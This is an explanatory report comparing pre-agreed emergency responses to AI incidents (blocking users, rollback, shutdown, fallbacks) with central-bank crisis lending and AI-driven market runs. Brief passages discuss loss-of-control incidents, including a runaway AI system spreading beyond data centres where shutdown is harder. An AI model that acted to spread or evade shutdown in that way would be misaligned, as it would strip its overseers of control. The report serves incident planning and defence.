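# Pre-agreed emergency responses to sudden AI incidents

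## What an emergency response to an AI incident consists of

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes serious harm or creates a near-term threat of it. An emergency response is the measures people take within minutes, hours or days to limit the harm, whereas ordinary regulation governs how companies build and sell AI systems. In a pre-agreed response, the parties have decided before an incident who may act, when, and how far they may go.

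A hypothetical case shows why those choices are hard. On a Friday evening, security staff at a national payment network discover that intruders in their systems are using a large AI model to write attack code and, through software that lets it run commands, to try stolen passwords on one machine after another. Several hundred hospitals use the same model to summarise patient records and check prescriptions. Switching it off would slow the intruders, but it would also take the tool away from the hospitals' night shifts, and some of those hospitals no longer have the staff to do the work by hand.

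### Who can act

The developer, the company that trained the model and decides how to release it, has the most precise controls. It can close one account or remove one function for all users while leaving the rest running.

The compute provider supplies the data centres or cloud service on which the model runs, and has less precise controls than the developer. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) point out in *Deployment corrections* that only the developer can restrict particular features. The compute provider may also be able to remove a model altogether, but contracts and technical permissions can limit this power.

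A regulator mostly acts by giving orders to one of these companies, and often it lacks the power to do so. The emergency shutdown order described in Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026), for example, is so far only a recommendation to California's legislature.

The developer's customers are easy to overlook, but they may also be able to stop the activity. When a model "sends an email", it only produces a request, and an ordinary program with access to the mail account sends the message. Perez (2026) concludes in *The Law of Stop* that whoever controls that program can halt the activity by revoking a password or cutting a connection, whatever the model produces. If the intruders are working through an innocent firm's AI agent (a model connected to tools that let it take actions), that firm may be able to stop them fastest.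 The payment network can defend its own machines, but it has no contract with the developer and can only ask others to stop the model.

### From blocking a user to full shutdown

The usual list of measures goes back to O'Brien and colleagues, who wrote for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group. Drawing on incident-response routines in cybersecurity, they described five categories of "deployment corrections" that a developer could apply to a model already in public use: restrictions on users, limits on how often people can use the model, restrictions on capabilities or features, restrictions on use cases, and shutdown. They intended developers to choose and combine these measures. They also advised a low threshold for gentle measures and a high one for severe measures, so that the response escalates in steps, with shutdown last.

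The table merges their two middle categories and puts the return to an earlier version in a separate row. The speeds are rough estimates for controls that the developer built and tested in advance.

| Measure | Who can carry it out | How fast | Who is hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block users | Developer; a customer, for its own users | Minutes, once someone has identified the accounts | The blocked users, some of them innocent |
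| Limit rates | Developer | Minutes | Heavy users, which may include a hospital group |
| Disable a capability or a use | Developer; a customer, for its own tools | Minutes for a filter or a tool, far longer for retraining | People with a legitimate need for it, such as security staff |
| Return to an earlier version | Developer | Minutes to hours if the old version is ready to run | Customers whose software needs the newer one |
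| Full shutdown | Developer or compute provider; a regulator can order it where the law allows | Minutes to hours | Everyone who relies on the model |

In the payment case, the developer would begin by blocking the intruders' accounts, if it can identify them. If it can't, it can restrict access to customers on an approved list (an allowlist), including the hospitals. *From Crisis to Control* (Neilon, 2024) takes the same step in a similar cyberattack scenario, and adds rate limits and restrictions on risky cyber functions to contain the remaining threat.

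The allowlist is probably the most valuable of these measures, because it keeps approved customers connected while cutting off everyone else, whereas a shutdown cuts off both. But attackers might break into approved customers' accounts and continue from there. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical scenarios, a company decides against keeping its approved customers connected for this reason. A developer that cannot be sure the hospitals' passwords are secure faces the same problem.

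Rate limits, such as a cap on prompts per hour, slow an attack but don't end it, so they are mainly useful for gaining time. Disabling a capability can mean filtering out anything that looks like malware, or stopping the model from browsing the web or running commands. This might be enough in the payment case. Hospitals that only want summaries of records don't need a model that can run commands on other machines.

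Rollback, the return to an earlier version, has grown in importance since 2023, when O'Brien and colleagues mentioned it mainly as a fallback for customers who lose the current model. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) listed preparation for rapid rollback as a separate mitigation. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) explains that rollback needs preparation because restoring service may require the old configuration, matching versions of the connected tools, and a snapshot of the system's stored memory. A rollback plan that nobody has tested can't be relied on, and the older model may have the same flaw as the current one.

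Full shutdown ranges from withdrawing the model from the market to cutting the power or destroying the files. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay within 16 hours and Meta pulled its science model Galactica within three days, but hardly anyone depended on either, as O'Brien and colleagues note. Shutdown is a more severe measure when people depend on the model. The defenders of the payment network, for example, may well be using the model that the regulator wants to switch off. People in other countries may depend on it too. A white paper summarised in the University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) counts the withdrawal of American models by government order as a threat to Britain's ability to protect its own networks.

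Other later work mostly refined how to choose among the measures and who should take them. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) placed the corrections within a layered defence, because testing before release will miss some risks. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) sorts accidents on two scales. The first covers how fast events move and how tightly the affected systems are connected. The second, which is the more worrying one for hospitals, covers how deeply AI is embedded in infrastructure. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) divides the work between companies, which restrict access to models, and compute providers, which suspend the hardware a runaway system would need to spread.

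### Support for those who depend on the model

Unlike the measures described so far, which all take something away, a second group gives something to people left exposed by an incident or by the response to it. Central-bank lending in a crisis is an example.

An emergency response starts with a fallback service. O'Brien and colleagues want developers and safety-critical customers to agree in advance on what it will be, whether an older model, ordinary software or human staff. Although human staff are the easiest fallback to write into a plan, they are the hardest to keep ready. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) argues that a fallback does not count as a control if the firm has documented it but not resourced it. If the hospital has let its manual prescription checks lapse, its fallback is "fictional", and the only way to discover this before an emergency is to run an exercise without the AI.

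A fallback model needs spare computing capacity. If several hundred hospitals switch to another model on the same evening, someone has to find the servers to run it, perhaps by taking them from less urgent work. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* recommends that states be able to control how computing power is allocated in an emergency.

Service contracts often promise a minimum of running time, so a developer that withdraws a dangerous model may owe customers refunds for the interruption. O'Brien and colleagues suggest contract exceptions for extraordinary cases. They also raise the idea of a shared fund, modelled on the clubs through which shipowners pool large losses. The fund would cover part of what a company loses when it has to withdraw a model, which could make developers less reluctant to do so. They do not specify the rules that would keep free riders out.

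Expert help is the easiest of the four to arrange early. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* proposes that companies vet outside specialists from government or independent bodies in advance, so that they can help patch a model or advise on the response. Vetting them during the emergency would use up the hours when their help is most useful.

Support and restriction depend on each other. A developer can shut the model down at nine in the evening if it already knows the hospitals have a working substitute, but otherwise it will probably spend half the night checking first.

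### What a shutdown does not reach

All this assumes a hosted model, which users reach over a network and its operator can restrict or stop. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters, the numbers that make up the trained model, and run a copy that the developer cannot recall. O'Brien and colleagues describe their restrictions as "largely unenforceable" for such models. The same problem can arise if someone steals a hosted model's parameters.

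That leaves the compute providers, which can turn off a copy on their own machines once somebody has traced it there. Most large-scale use of AI runs in big data centres, including much of the use of open-weight models. According to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), shutdown is fairly straightforward while a system stays within data centres and much harder once it has spread to personal computers. If the intruders in the payment network were running an open-weight model on their own hardware, none of the measures in the table would affect them, and the network would have to rely entirely on its own defences.

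Stopping a model, hosted or not, also does not undo what it has already done. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* gives the example of an agent that has sent a payment instruction. Halting the agent may leave the instruction in force, so someone has to check whether the payment is pending or complete. In the payment case, the intruders keep the attack code the model wrote for them, and any password it found still works. A stop at one point may also leave activity running at another, so the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, in interim advice of August 2026 summarised by Gulf News, recommends being able to cut an agent's network access and its link to the model, as well as end its processes.

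Repairing the damage is therefore a separate task. A second transaction can sometimes reverse the first. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* recommends identifying irreversible actions before enabling the system and putting stricter controls on them.

### Three degrees of preparation

The least demanding form of preparation is a written plan that names the people responsible and sets out what they should do. Organisations can start from a template such as the Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025). Hengesbaugh (2026), in *Thought for the week*, observes that many organisations have tested plans for cyberattacks but few have updated them for AI. AI developers' own plans have also lacked detail. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised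 to develop incident procedures but described none, in a policy the company has since rewritten. Lack of preparation can cause overreaction as well as delay. Japan's AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI) warns that an organisation that cannot tell how far an incident extends may suspend far more than it needs to.

An agreement between parties goes further than a developer's internal plan, because it binds the other parties too and lets them hold the developer to it. The developer's contract with a hospital can permit sudden restrictions and require the hospital to maintain a fallback. A developer and its compute provider can agree on which of them acts in each kind of incident and when each must inform the other.

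An automatic rule is faster because nobody has to make a decision during the emergency. Microsoft points out that a gap in a safety filter produces thousands of harmful outputs before a human reviewer sees the first. Finance has faced the same problem. In 2012, a software fault cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in under an hour.

Another invented scenario from O'Brien and colleagues combines an automatic rule with a written plan. A model starts giving answers unrelated to what users asked. When users mark more than 3 per cent of answers as unsatisfactory, the system cuts off everyone except essential customers on an allowlist. This gives the security team a few hours to investigate, and by five in the morning it has concluded that someone has hacked the service. The chief executive is asleep, but the plan lets the team's leader order a full shutdown without waking anybody,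 and the leader does so.

Automatic rules can also fire when nothing is wrong. If the threshold is too low, hospitals lose service over a false alarm. And if user complaints trigger the cutoff, someone could use a crowd of fake accounts to set it off on purpose. Automatic action seems best suited to measures that are mild or quickly reversible, with a person deciding on anything that would take the hospitals offline.

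### Five questions for every case

Any arrangement for an AI emergency, whether a company policy, a statute or a lending scheme, has to specify who decides, what triggers the decision, what measure is taken, who pays, and how the measure ends.

It is often unclear who has the authority to decide on a response. Perez had two language models classify some 1,400 reported AI incidents and found no stop of any kind in about 80 per cent of the 1,213 retained for analysis. Where a stop was possible but absent, and the harm was informational, economic or societal, mostly someone had a practical means of intervening but nobody had clear legal or institutional authority to use it. For physical harms and for agents, the technical means was mostly missing. The percentages deserve some caution because they rest on machine classification and on incidents that somebody chose to report, but the distinction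 is useful because a better off-switch does not help a company that is unsure whether it may use it.

The Cato Institute's *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* argues that triggering an emergency response should require objective, verifiable findings, not just public anxiety or a laboratory's unexamined warning. This protects against abuse, but in the payment case the money may be gone before the findings are verified. One option is to accept weaker evidence for milder measures. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the state's proposal calls for the least restrictive measure that removes the threat.

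Who pays for a shutdown matters for both fairness and incentives. A developer that bears the whole cost will hesitate to shut its system down, but the hospitals will press it to delay if they bear the cost instead.

How the measure ends gets the least attention of the five. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found none that fully explained when operation may resume. Someone still has to decide on Saturday morning whether the model can be turned back on, and on what evidence. The hospitals will be asking for it, and the developer will lose money every hour it stays off. O'Brien and colleagues want outside testers involved and an extremely high standard for restoring any model found capable of causing a catastrophe, which may mean it stays off permanently.

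## How central banks lend in a crisis

Central banks have more practice than anyone else at supporting firms in an emergency on terms agreed in advance. In a banking panic, the central bank acts as lender of last resort, lending to sound banks when nobody else will. Banks need this support because even a sound bank can run out of cash within hours.

### A bank run in numbers

Suppose a bank owes its depositors 100, which they can withdraw at any time. It holds 10 in cash, plus loans that will bring in 95 when the borrowers repay them. If the bank sells the loans today, it will get only 60, because a buyer with no time to inspect them will pay less. Counting the loans at 95, the bank has assets of 105 against debts of 100, so it is solvent.

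A rumour starts, and depositors ask to withdraw 40. The bank pays the first 10 in cash and has to sell loans to raise the other 30. At today's prices, it has to sell half its loans, which would have brought in 47.5 if it had kept them. The bank is left with loans worth 47.5 and still owes 60 to the depositors who stayed, so it is insolvent by 12.5, although none of its borrowers has missed a payment.

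Now suppose the central bank lends the bank 30 and takes some of its loans as collateral, property the lender can keep if the borrower doesn't repay. The bank pays out the 40 without selling any loans. When its loans mature, it collects 95, repays the central bank 31 (the 30 plus 1 of interest), pays the remaining depositors their 60, and has 4 left.

This bank was illiquid: it had enough assets but could not turn them into cash in time. An insolvent bank owes more than its assets will ever bring in, and borrowing does not change that. If the same loans were going to bring in only 85, the central bank would still get its 31 back because it holds the collateral, leaving 54 to cover the 60 owed to the remaining depositors. The depositors who ran would have lost nothing, so anyone who suspects that a bank is insolvent has a good reason to run, whether or not the central bank lends.

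Depositors can have a reason to run even from the solvent bank. If they all come at once, it can raise only 70, so the first in the queue are repaid in full and the last get nothing. The economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig published the best-known model of such self-fulfilling runs in 1983. In *Guarantor of Last Resort* (2019), the legal scholar Kathryn Judge explains that depositors who are worried only about others withdrawing will leave their money in the bank once they know it can borrow against its loans. In theory, the lender can then prevent a run without lending anything.

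### Bagehot's rule

The classic advice to central banks comes from *Lombard Street* (1873), a book on the London money market by Bagehot, the editor of *The Economist*. Later writers condensed it into the rule that central banks should lend freely to sound borrowers, on good collateral, at a high rate. Bagehot himself gave two rules, one on the rate and one on the collateral, and explained his reasons for each.

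Lending freely is meant to stop the alarm. Bagehot thought nothing would spread alarm faster than refusing a borrower with good security, since the whole market would hear of it within half an hour. He thought stopping halfway would be just as bad, because the central bank would have spent its reserve without calming anyone. In 1866, after the finance house Overend and Gurney collapsed, the Bank of England had under £6 million in reserve and lent £13 million in a few days. The reserve ran out and the government had to help. Bagehot still defended the lending, arguing that if the Bank had refused, the other banks would have withdrawn their deposits and it would have lost the reserve anyway.

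Good collateral protects the lender from loss, but how the lender decides what counts as good matters. Bagehot wanted the Bank to accept whatever bankers lend on in ordinary times, because in a panic almost everything looks like bad security. In the example above, a central bank that valued the loans at their panic price would lend at most 60 against all of them, and the bank would still fail in a run of more than 70.

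Lending only to sound borrowers keeps public money out of banks that are going to fail anyway. Bagehot worried little about refusing the rest, whom he described as a feeble minority afraid even to look frightened in case someone noticed they were unsound. He also assumed that a lender could tell sound borrowers from unsound ones, which has turned out to be the hardest part.

Bagehot meant the high rate to work as "a heavy fine on unreasonable timidity". It discourages people from borrowing just in case, and he wanted the Bank to raise it early so that they would pay it from the start. The high rate also protected the Bank's reserve, but this matters much less now because a modern central bank can create the money it lends. A high rate still discourages precautionary borrowing, but if only a desperate bank would pay it, borrowing becomes a sign of desperation, a drawback that Bagehot did not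 dwell on.

### What has to be ready beforehand

A central bank that has not prepared before a run will probably lend too late. It needs legal authority to lend, a list of who may borrow, collateral that it has already valued and taken in, and staff and systems that have handled the transaction before.

The US Federal Reserve (the Fed) can lend in a crisis under two sources of authority. Banks can borrow from its discount window, which is a standing facility: it has published terms and is always open to banks that meet them. For other borrowers, section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act allows emergency loans in "unusual and exigent circumstances". Since the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the Fed has needed the Treasury's approval for any programme under that section.

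Accepting collateral takes time because the lender has to check who owns each asset, whether it could legally seize it, and what it is worth. The lender then lends somewhat less than that value, a reduction known as a haircut, to cover the risk that the price falls. A bank can complete these steps before a crisis and leave the assets with the central bank. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve’s Discount Window* notes that the Fed can lend quickly to banks that have signed up and pledged collateral in advance.

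Many banks still don't want to borrow because they fear the stigma if others find out. Until 2003 the Fed discouraged banks from using its discount window in normal times. It then made approval easier, partly to reduce the stigma, but the problem persisted. Bank Director (2024) reported that Bill Demchak, chief executive of the bank PNC, thinks borrowing there for anything other than a test amounts to telling the world that you have failed. A banker who thinks like that will put off borrowing until the run is well under way. He may also see little point in lodging collateral for a loan he never means to take.

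### 2008: legal power and little else

The crisis of 2007–09 reached firms that the discount window did not cover, including the insurer American International Group (AIG). On 16 September 2008 the Federal Reserve (2008) announced that it would lend AIG up to $85 billion for two years under section 13(3), because it had concluded that a disorderly failure could make an already fragile situation much worse.

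The terms of the loan to AIG were harsh. AIG would pay interest at 8.5 percentage points above Libor, the rate at which banks lent to one another. It pledged all its assets and gave the government 79.9 per cent of its equity and a veto over dividends. It also owed a fee of 2 per cent of the whole facility, or $1.7 billion, and a charge of 8.5 per cent a year on money it had not drawn, according to Insurance Journal's *AIG Signs Definitive Agreement with Fed of New York for $85B Credit* (2008). The New York Fed's *Statement by the FRBNY Regarding AIG Transaction* (2008) described the loan as giving AIG time to carry out a plan, with a possible profit for taxpayers.

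The Federal Reserve kept the original terms of its loan to AIG for eight weeks. AIG generally paid its interest and fees by adding them to the debt, so the high rate weakened the company further. On 10 November the Federal Reserve (2008) cut the margin from 8.5 percentage points to 3 and the fee on undrawn money to 0.75 per cent. The Treasury bought $40 billion of new AIG shares, which allowed the Fed to reduce its facility to $60 billion. AIG needed new capital as well as a loan, so its problem was closer to insolvency than to illiquidity.

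Before September, little of this existed except the legal power, which had hardly been used. *Lender of Last Resort* (Scott and Kortje, 2025) reports that before 2008 the Fed had lent under section 13(3) only between 1932 and 1936, for a total of $1.5 million. The Fed had to settle AIG's collateral, price and ownership terms during the emergency. Chatham House, the London policy institute, fairly credits the wider response partly to existing agencies and laws, but the agencies also had to do a good deal that nobody had planned. Besides lending, regulators guaranteed debts, sometimes by stretching their legal authority.

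Judge goes further and calls it largely a fiction that the Fed followed Bagehot in this period. The Fed supported AIG, whose creditworthiness was doubtful, took collateral of uncertain value in the rescue of the investment bank Bear Stearns, and mostly lent at attractive rates. The intervention as a whole may still have been worth it. Judge cites an estimate by Alan Blinder and Mark Zandi that American output fell by 4 per cent with government action and would have fallen by 14 per cent without it. Nobody can observe the second figure, so it depends heavily on their model.

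### March 2023: collateral in the wrong place

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) could borrow from the discount window because it was a bank. It served start-ups and their investors, and about 94 per cent of its deposits were above the $250,000 limit on American deposit insurance. It had put much of the money into long-term government-backed bonds. When interest rates rose, the market value of the bonds it meant to hold to maturity fell to $76.2 billion, while it carried them on its books at $91.3 billion. The loss of $15.1 billion was nearly as large as the bank's equity of about $16 billion.

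On 8 March SVB announced that it had sold other securities at a loss and wanted to raise new capital. The next day customers asked for $42 billion, a quarter of its deposits, in the largest one-day run in American history. Scott and Kortje reconstruct what the bank tried that afternoon:

- It asked for $20 billion from its Federal Home Loan Bank, a government-sponsored lender that had plenty of SVB's collateral already. That lender raises money by selling bonds, and too little of the business day was left to sell enough of them.
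- It asked the same lender to pass $20 billion of collateral to the Fed, where SVB had only $5.3 billion lodged at the end of 2022. The paperwork could not be done that day.
- It asked BNY Mellon, which held its securities, to send $20 billion of them to the Fed. BNY Mellon stayed open late for the purpose, but the Fed wanted a test trade first, the transfer system closed at seven in the evening, New York time, and the Fed declined to extend the deadline.

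SVB ended the day almost $1 billion short. The securities arrived at the Fed the next morning. By then the bank expected another $100 billion of withdrawals, and California's banking regulator closed it before it opened for the day.

Scott and Kortje argue that SVB was only illiquid, and that it had enough assets to secure a much larger loan if the Fed had valued them generously. The Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank* says that the bank lacked the cash or collateral to meet such rapid outflows, and the California regulator cited insolvency as well as inadequate liquidity. Scott and Kortje have some grounds to complain that the Fed never published the calculation behind its view.

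The argument about SVB is weaker than it is made to sound. In the worked example, the loans were cheap because of the rush to sell, and their price would have recovered once the panic ended. SVB's bonds were cheap because interest rates had risen, so the end of the panic would not have restored their value. The buyer of SVB's loan book also paid about $16.5 billion less than its recorded value, though a hurried auction may explain part of the discount. SVB was probably so close to insolvency that whether it counted as solvent depended on which prices were used to value its assets.

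The lack of preparation is easier to establish. The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* from its own review says that SVB had failed its internal liquidity tests and had no workable plan for getting cash under stress. On the Fed's side, the transfer deadline could be moved, because the Fed extended it for the next bank in trouble, Signature Bank of New York. Signature got a loan but ran out of acceptable collateral, partly because the Fed would not accept its loans to borrowers with foreign partners. Regulators closed the bank on Sunday 12 March.

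That Sunday the authorities took two steps that nobody had set up in advance for this purpose. They guaranteed all deposits at the two failed banks under a legal exception for threats to the whole system. Since Dodd-Frank, that exception has covered only banks that have already failed, so they could not use it to keep a bank from failing. The Fed also created the Bank Term Funding Program under section 13(3), with $25 billion of Treasury money to absorb losses. Scott and Kortje, and the Federal Reserve's original term sheet, show how far the program departed from the discount window.

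| | Discount window | Bank Term Funding Program |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Standing facility for banks | Temporary, open for new loans until 11 March 2024 |
| Longest loan | Four months | One year |
| What banks could pledge | Many assets, including loans | Government-backed securities they owned by 12 March 2023 |
| Value of the collateral | Market value less a haircut | Face value |
| Price | The Fed's published discount rate | A one-year market rate plus 0.1 percentage points |
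| Outstanding in mid-March 2023 | $152.9 billion | $11.9 billion |
| Outstanding on 28 February 2024 | $2.2 billion | $164 billion |

Lending at face value directly addressed the problem that had caused SVB to fail, because a bank whose bonds had lost a sixth of their value could borrow as if they had lost nothing. The programme followed Bagehot's rule by lending freely, but broke it by charging a low rate and accepting collateral worth less than the loan. The cut-off date at least stopped banks from buying cheap bonds and pledging them at face value.

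In the first week, though, banks borrowed overwhelmingly from the existing discount window. Brookings' *What did the Fed do after Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank* cites a guess by the Bank Policy Institute, a bank lobby group, that banks already had collateral there or knew the procedure better. If the guess is right, preparation mattered more that week than generous terms did. The heavy use of the window also suggests that the stigma of borrowing from it weakens when everybody is borrowing at once.

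The Federal Reserve's *Periodic Report* (2025) records that banks repaid every loan under the new programme, that the programme brought in about $9 billion in interest and other revenue, and that the Fed lost nothing. Scott and Kortje think that until January 2024 some banks borrowed to earn an easy profit rather than because they were in distress. The Fed then set a minimum lending rate equal to the rate it pays banks on their deposits with it.

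First Republic, a bank for wealthy customers, failed even though it had plenty of emergency money. Eleven large banks deposited $30 billion with it on 16 March, and it borrowed up to $109 billion at the discount window and $13.8 billion from the new programme. By the end of the month it had lost more than $100 billion of deposits, and customers kept withdrawing money. The replacement money cost it more than its assets earned, and on 1 May regulators seized it and sold it to JPMorgan. Emergency lending kept First Republic open for seven weeks, which gave regulators time to arrange a buyer before they closed it. The three failures together cost the deposit insurance fund about $38 billion, including $16.3 billion for the guarantee for uninsured depositors. Banks pay for this through special and regular charges, and may pass some of it on to customers.

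### Moral hazard

A rescue may encourage the next crisis by creating moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear part of the loss. Depositors who expect the government to protect them have little reason to ask what their bank does with their money, so the bank can take more risk without paying more for its funds.

Judge argues that the obvious remedy, a government announcement that it will never rescue anyone, would fail because nobody would believe it. The announcement would be a pre-commitment, which means binding oneself now to a later action that one might then prefer to avoid. Once a panic starts, the damage reaches people who never took the risk, and a government that can stop it will. Everyone can see that breaking the promise will be less damaging than keeping it, so the promise would not be a credible commitment.

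An Act of 1844 separated the reserve backing the currency from the Bank of England's banking reserve, which limited how much the Bank could lend in a panic. The government let the Bank set the law aside in all three real panics, in 1847, 1857 and 1866, and Bagehot observed that the world now relied on the government to do so again.

If rescues are going to happen, lenders can at least make them expensive for the borrower. Bagehot's high rate was partly meant to do this, and AIG's shareholders gave up four-fifths of the company. But the government cut AIG's interest rate within two months, and the next borrower of that size may expect the same. Another approach is to require banks to accept supervision and hold more capital before a crisis. This depends on supervisors acting on what they find. Fed supervisors noticed SVB's exposure to interest rates in examinations from 2020 onwards, but were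 still preparing to downgrade its rating when it failed.

SVB also complicates the moral hazard argument. Its ten largest depositors had an average of $1.3 billion each in the bank, almost none of it insured, so they had strong reason to watch it closely. Yet they seem to have paid little attention until the second week of March, then withdrew their money within hours. Perhaps they had assumed all along that someone would rescue them. They were rescued, and large depositors at other banks will have noticed.

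### Saying so in advance, or keeping quiet

Central bankers have sometimes tried to avoid the problem by not saying what they would do, a policy known as constructive ambiguity. The argument is that a bank that cannot count on a rescue has to keep more cash and take fewer risks. Publishing a list of terms also invites banks to arrange their affairs so that they just qualify, and it commits the central bank to a promise it might later break.

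Bagehot thought the Bank of England was making a serious mistake by never saying how much it would lend in a panic or on what security. No one knew, for example, whether it would accept railway bonds, which he considered safer than Indian government stock. He argued that this uncertainty would give England more panics and worse ones, because people calm down when they know that the Bank has the money and will use it. Scott and Kortje want the Fed to publicise its intention to support banks in a crisis for much the same reason. Vagueness is probably also more frightening for sound medium-sized banks, which have no idea whether they would be rescued, than for giant banks, which can guess that the government won't let them fail.

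The two camps are partly talking about different borrowers. A central bank could publish exactly what it will lend to a solvent bank, and against which assets, while saying nothing about insolvent ones. The discount window works roughly like this, and banks need to know which assets qualify so they can lodge the right collateral in advance. But on the evening of 9 March 2023 it was far from clear whether SVB was solvent, and experts still disagreed two years later.

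### A guarantor of last resort

Judge thinks that lending is often the wrong tool, however well the central bank prepares. A loan stops a run only if depositors know that the bank is solvent and has enough collateral that the central bank will accept. They usually know neither, since the appeal of a deposit is not having to study the bank's books. Runs also tend to start when depositors have good reason to worry. In that case, Judge argues, drawing on Charles Calomiris and Urooj Khan, a secured loan can make things worse, because the central bank gets first claim on the best assets and less is left for the remaining depositors if the bank fails.

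A guarantee avoids this. If the government promises to pay depositors whatever happens to the bank, they no longer need to know anything about the bank, and it makes no difference whether they feared its bad loans or each other's withdrawals. Judge therefore proposed that Congress create an Emergency Guarantee Authority, which would let the Treasury Secretary guarantee deposits and other short-term debts, inside or outside the banking system. The Secretary would choose which debts to guarantee and on what terms, but would have to follow set procedures and report on what was done, and could not guarantee the same claims again. All guarantees would expire two years after the power was first used.

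The proposal deliberately leaves unclear who will get help but fixes the date on which help ends. The guarantees are meant to give officials time to find out what is wrong and Congress time to decide who should bear the losses. Judge would give the power to the Treasury because rescues produce winners and losers, and she wants elected officials to answer for them. Hal Scott and Eric Posner would prefer to give it to the Fed.

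The bank runs of March 2023, four years after Judge's article, mostly support its diagnosis. First Republic borrowed enormous sums on good terms, but depositors kept leaving. It is less clear whether a guarantee would have saved it or only kept a loss-making bank open for longer. Guarantees put far more public money at risk than secured loans do, and they work only if people believe the government can pay. They may also matter less than they seem to. In a study Judge cites, Luc Laeven and Fabian Valencia found that banks' need for emergency loans responded more to a comprehensive restructuring plan than to the announcement of a blanket guarantee.

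Judge relies on the two-year limit to keep officials working on such a plan. But the limit is itself a pre-commitment, and Congress would be under great pressure to extend it in the twenty-third month of a bad recession. Governments set aside the Act of 1844, which was also law, whenever it began to cause harm.

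## Automatic lending and trading halts for market crises driven by AI

Central banks could respond to a run driven by AI by lending to banks. Some banks already use AI to manage their cash, and in a scare their systems might all sell assets and withdraw funding within minutes. Jon Danielsson of the London School of Economics and Andreas Uthemann of the Bank of Canada have modelled such a run. They want central-bank loans to start automatically, because a crisis that fast would leave officials no time to meet. Stock exchanges already halt trading automatically, and the record of those halts gives some idea of what happens when traders know the rule in advance.

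### Run or stay

In *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) describe a market with many small investors, some of them people and the rest AI systems. After a shock, each investor either runs, by selling or withdrawing funding, or stays, without knowing what the others will do. A crisis follows if the share of investors who run reaches the strength of the system, θ (theta). If θ is 0.3, for example, a crisis happens once 30 per cent have run.

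An investor who runs earns nothing, whether or not there is a crisis. Staying costs c, such as the interest on a loan that finances the position, and brings in b if there is no crisis. If c is 4 and b is 10, an investor who stays gains 6 without a crisis and loses 4 with one, so staying is worthwhile when the chance of avoiding a crisis is above 40 per cent.

Each investor has a slightly inaccurate estimate of θ and runs if the estimate falls below some cut-off. An investor whose estimate is right at the cut-off cannot tell whether most of the others are above or below it, so treats every size of run, from nobody to everybody, as equally likely. If θ is 0.4, this investor sees a 40 per cent chance that the run will be too small to cause a crisis, which makes running and staying equally attractive. A crisis therefore occurs whenever the system's strength is below 0.4, which is c divided by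 b.

So far, everyone who runs gets out. The model then gives AI systems an advantage in speed. They always succeed in getting out, while people succeed only with probability p and otherwise end up as if they had stayed. If μ (mu) is the share of investors that are AI systems, the critical strength below which a crisis occurs is

θ* = (c/b) × [(1 − μ)p + μ]

Suppose people who try to withdraw succeed half the time. The critical strength is then 0.2 if all the investors are people, 0.3 if half are AI systems, and 0.4 if all are. A market with a strength of 0.25 would survive with only human investors but fail if AI systems replaced half of them. The AI systems' withdrawals succeed more often and so do more damage, which gives everyone else, including the people, a stronger reason to withdraw.

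Similarity between AI systems may make more than one outcome self-fulfilling. In the model Danielsson and Uthemann use, investors who rely mostly on the same public information might respond to the same news by all staying because they expect the others to stay, or all running because they expect the others to run. They take this result from earlier work by Christian Hellwig and think it applies to AI because a few vendors supply most of the models, and Bloomberg, LSEG and S&P supply much of the data.

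### What the model leaves out

The formula shows that with more fast investors, a crisis becomes possible in a stronger system. The model also implies that better private information does not change the critical strength, but means that either almost nobody or almost everybody runs.

Much of the rest is conjecture. Danielsson and Uthemann assume that AI improves shared information more than private information, which makes several outcomes possible. If it improved private information more, the effect would be the opposite. They also assume that AI systems always manage to exit the market. This is hard to believe in a market made up entirely of AI systems, because they would all be trying to sell and none would be buying.

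They also argue that speed matters because the first to sell gets the best price. The lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence* (Danielsson, 2026) give the example of Archegos, an investment fund that collapsed in 2021. Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank, which had lent to it, sold early and lost little, while Credit Suisse lost $5.5 billion and Nomura $2.87 billion. But in the formal game, everyone chooses at the same time, and everyone who gets out is paid the same. The game also does not model how long a crisis takes, so the prediction that crises will take minutes or hours instead of days or weeks does not follow from it.

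The most important omission for emergency planning is the central bank, which is not a player in the game. Danielsson and Uthemann's claim that AI systems are more likely to run if they think the authorities are unprepared is therefore an argument, not a result. It is a plausible one, and a small addition to the model shows why. Suppose investors are certain that the central bank will immediately replace lost funding, up to a tenth of the total. A crisis now takes a larger run, and the critical strength in the half-AI market falls from 0.3 to 0.2, the same as with human investors alone. If investors expect the money to arrive too late, the critical strength stays at 0.3. (The paper says that automatic lending would "raise the cut-off", but in its own formula a higher cut-off means more crises.)

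Some experimental evidence suggests that AI systems can cause runs on banks that could have survived. Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, had large language models play fifteen depositors over twelve rounds. In each round, every depositor gave its probability of withdrawing, and a simulation used that probability to draw whether it did. The bank would have survived if enough depositors had stayed, but it failed in 77 per cent of the games. With four of the seven models tested, it failed in every game.

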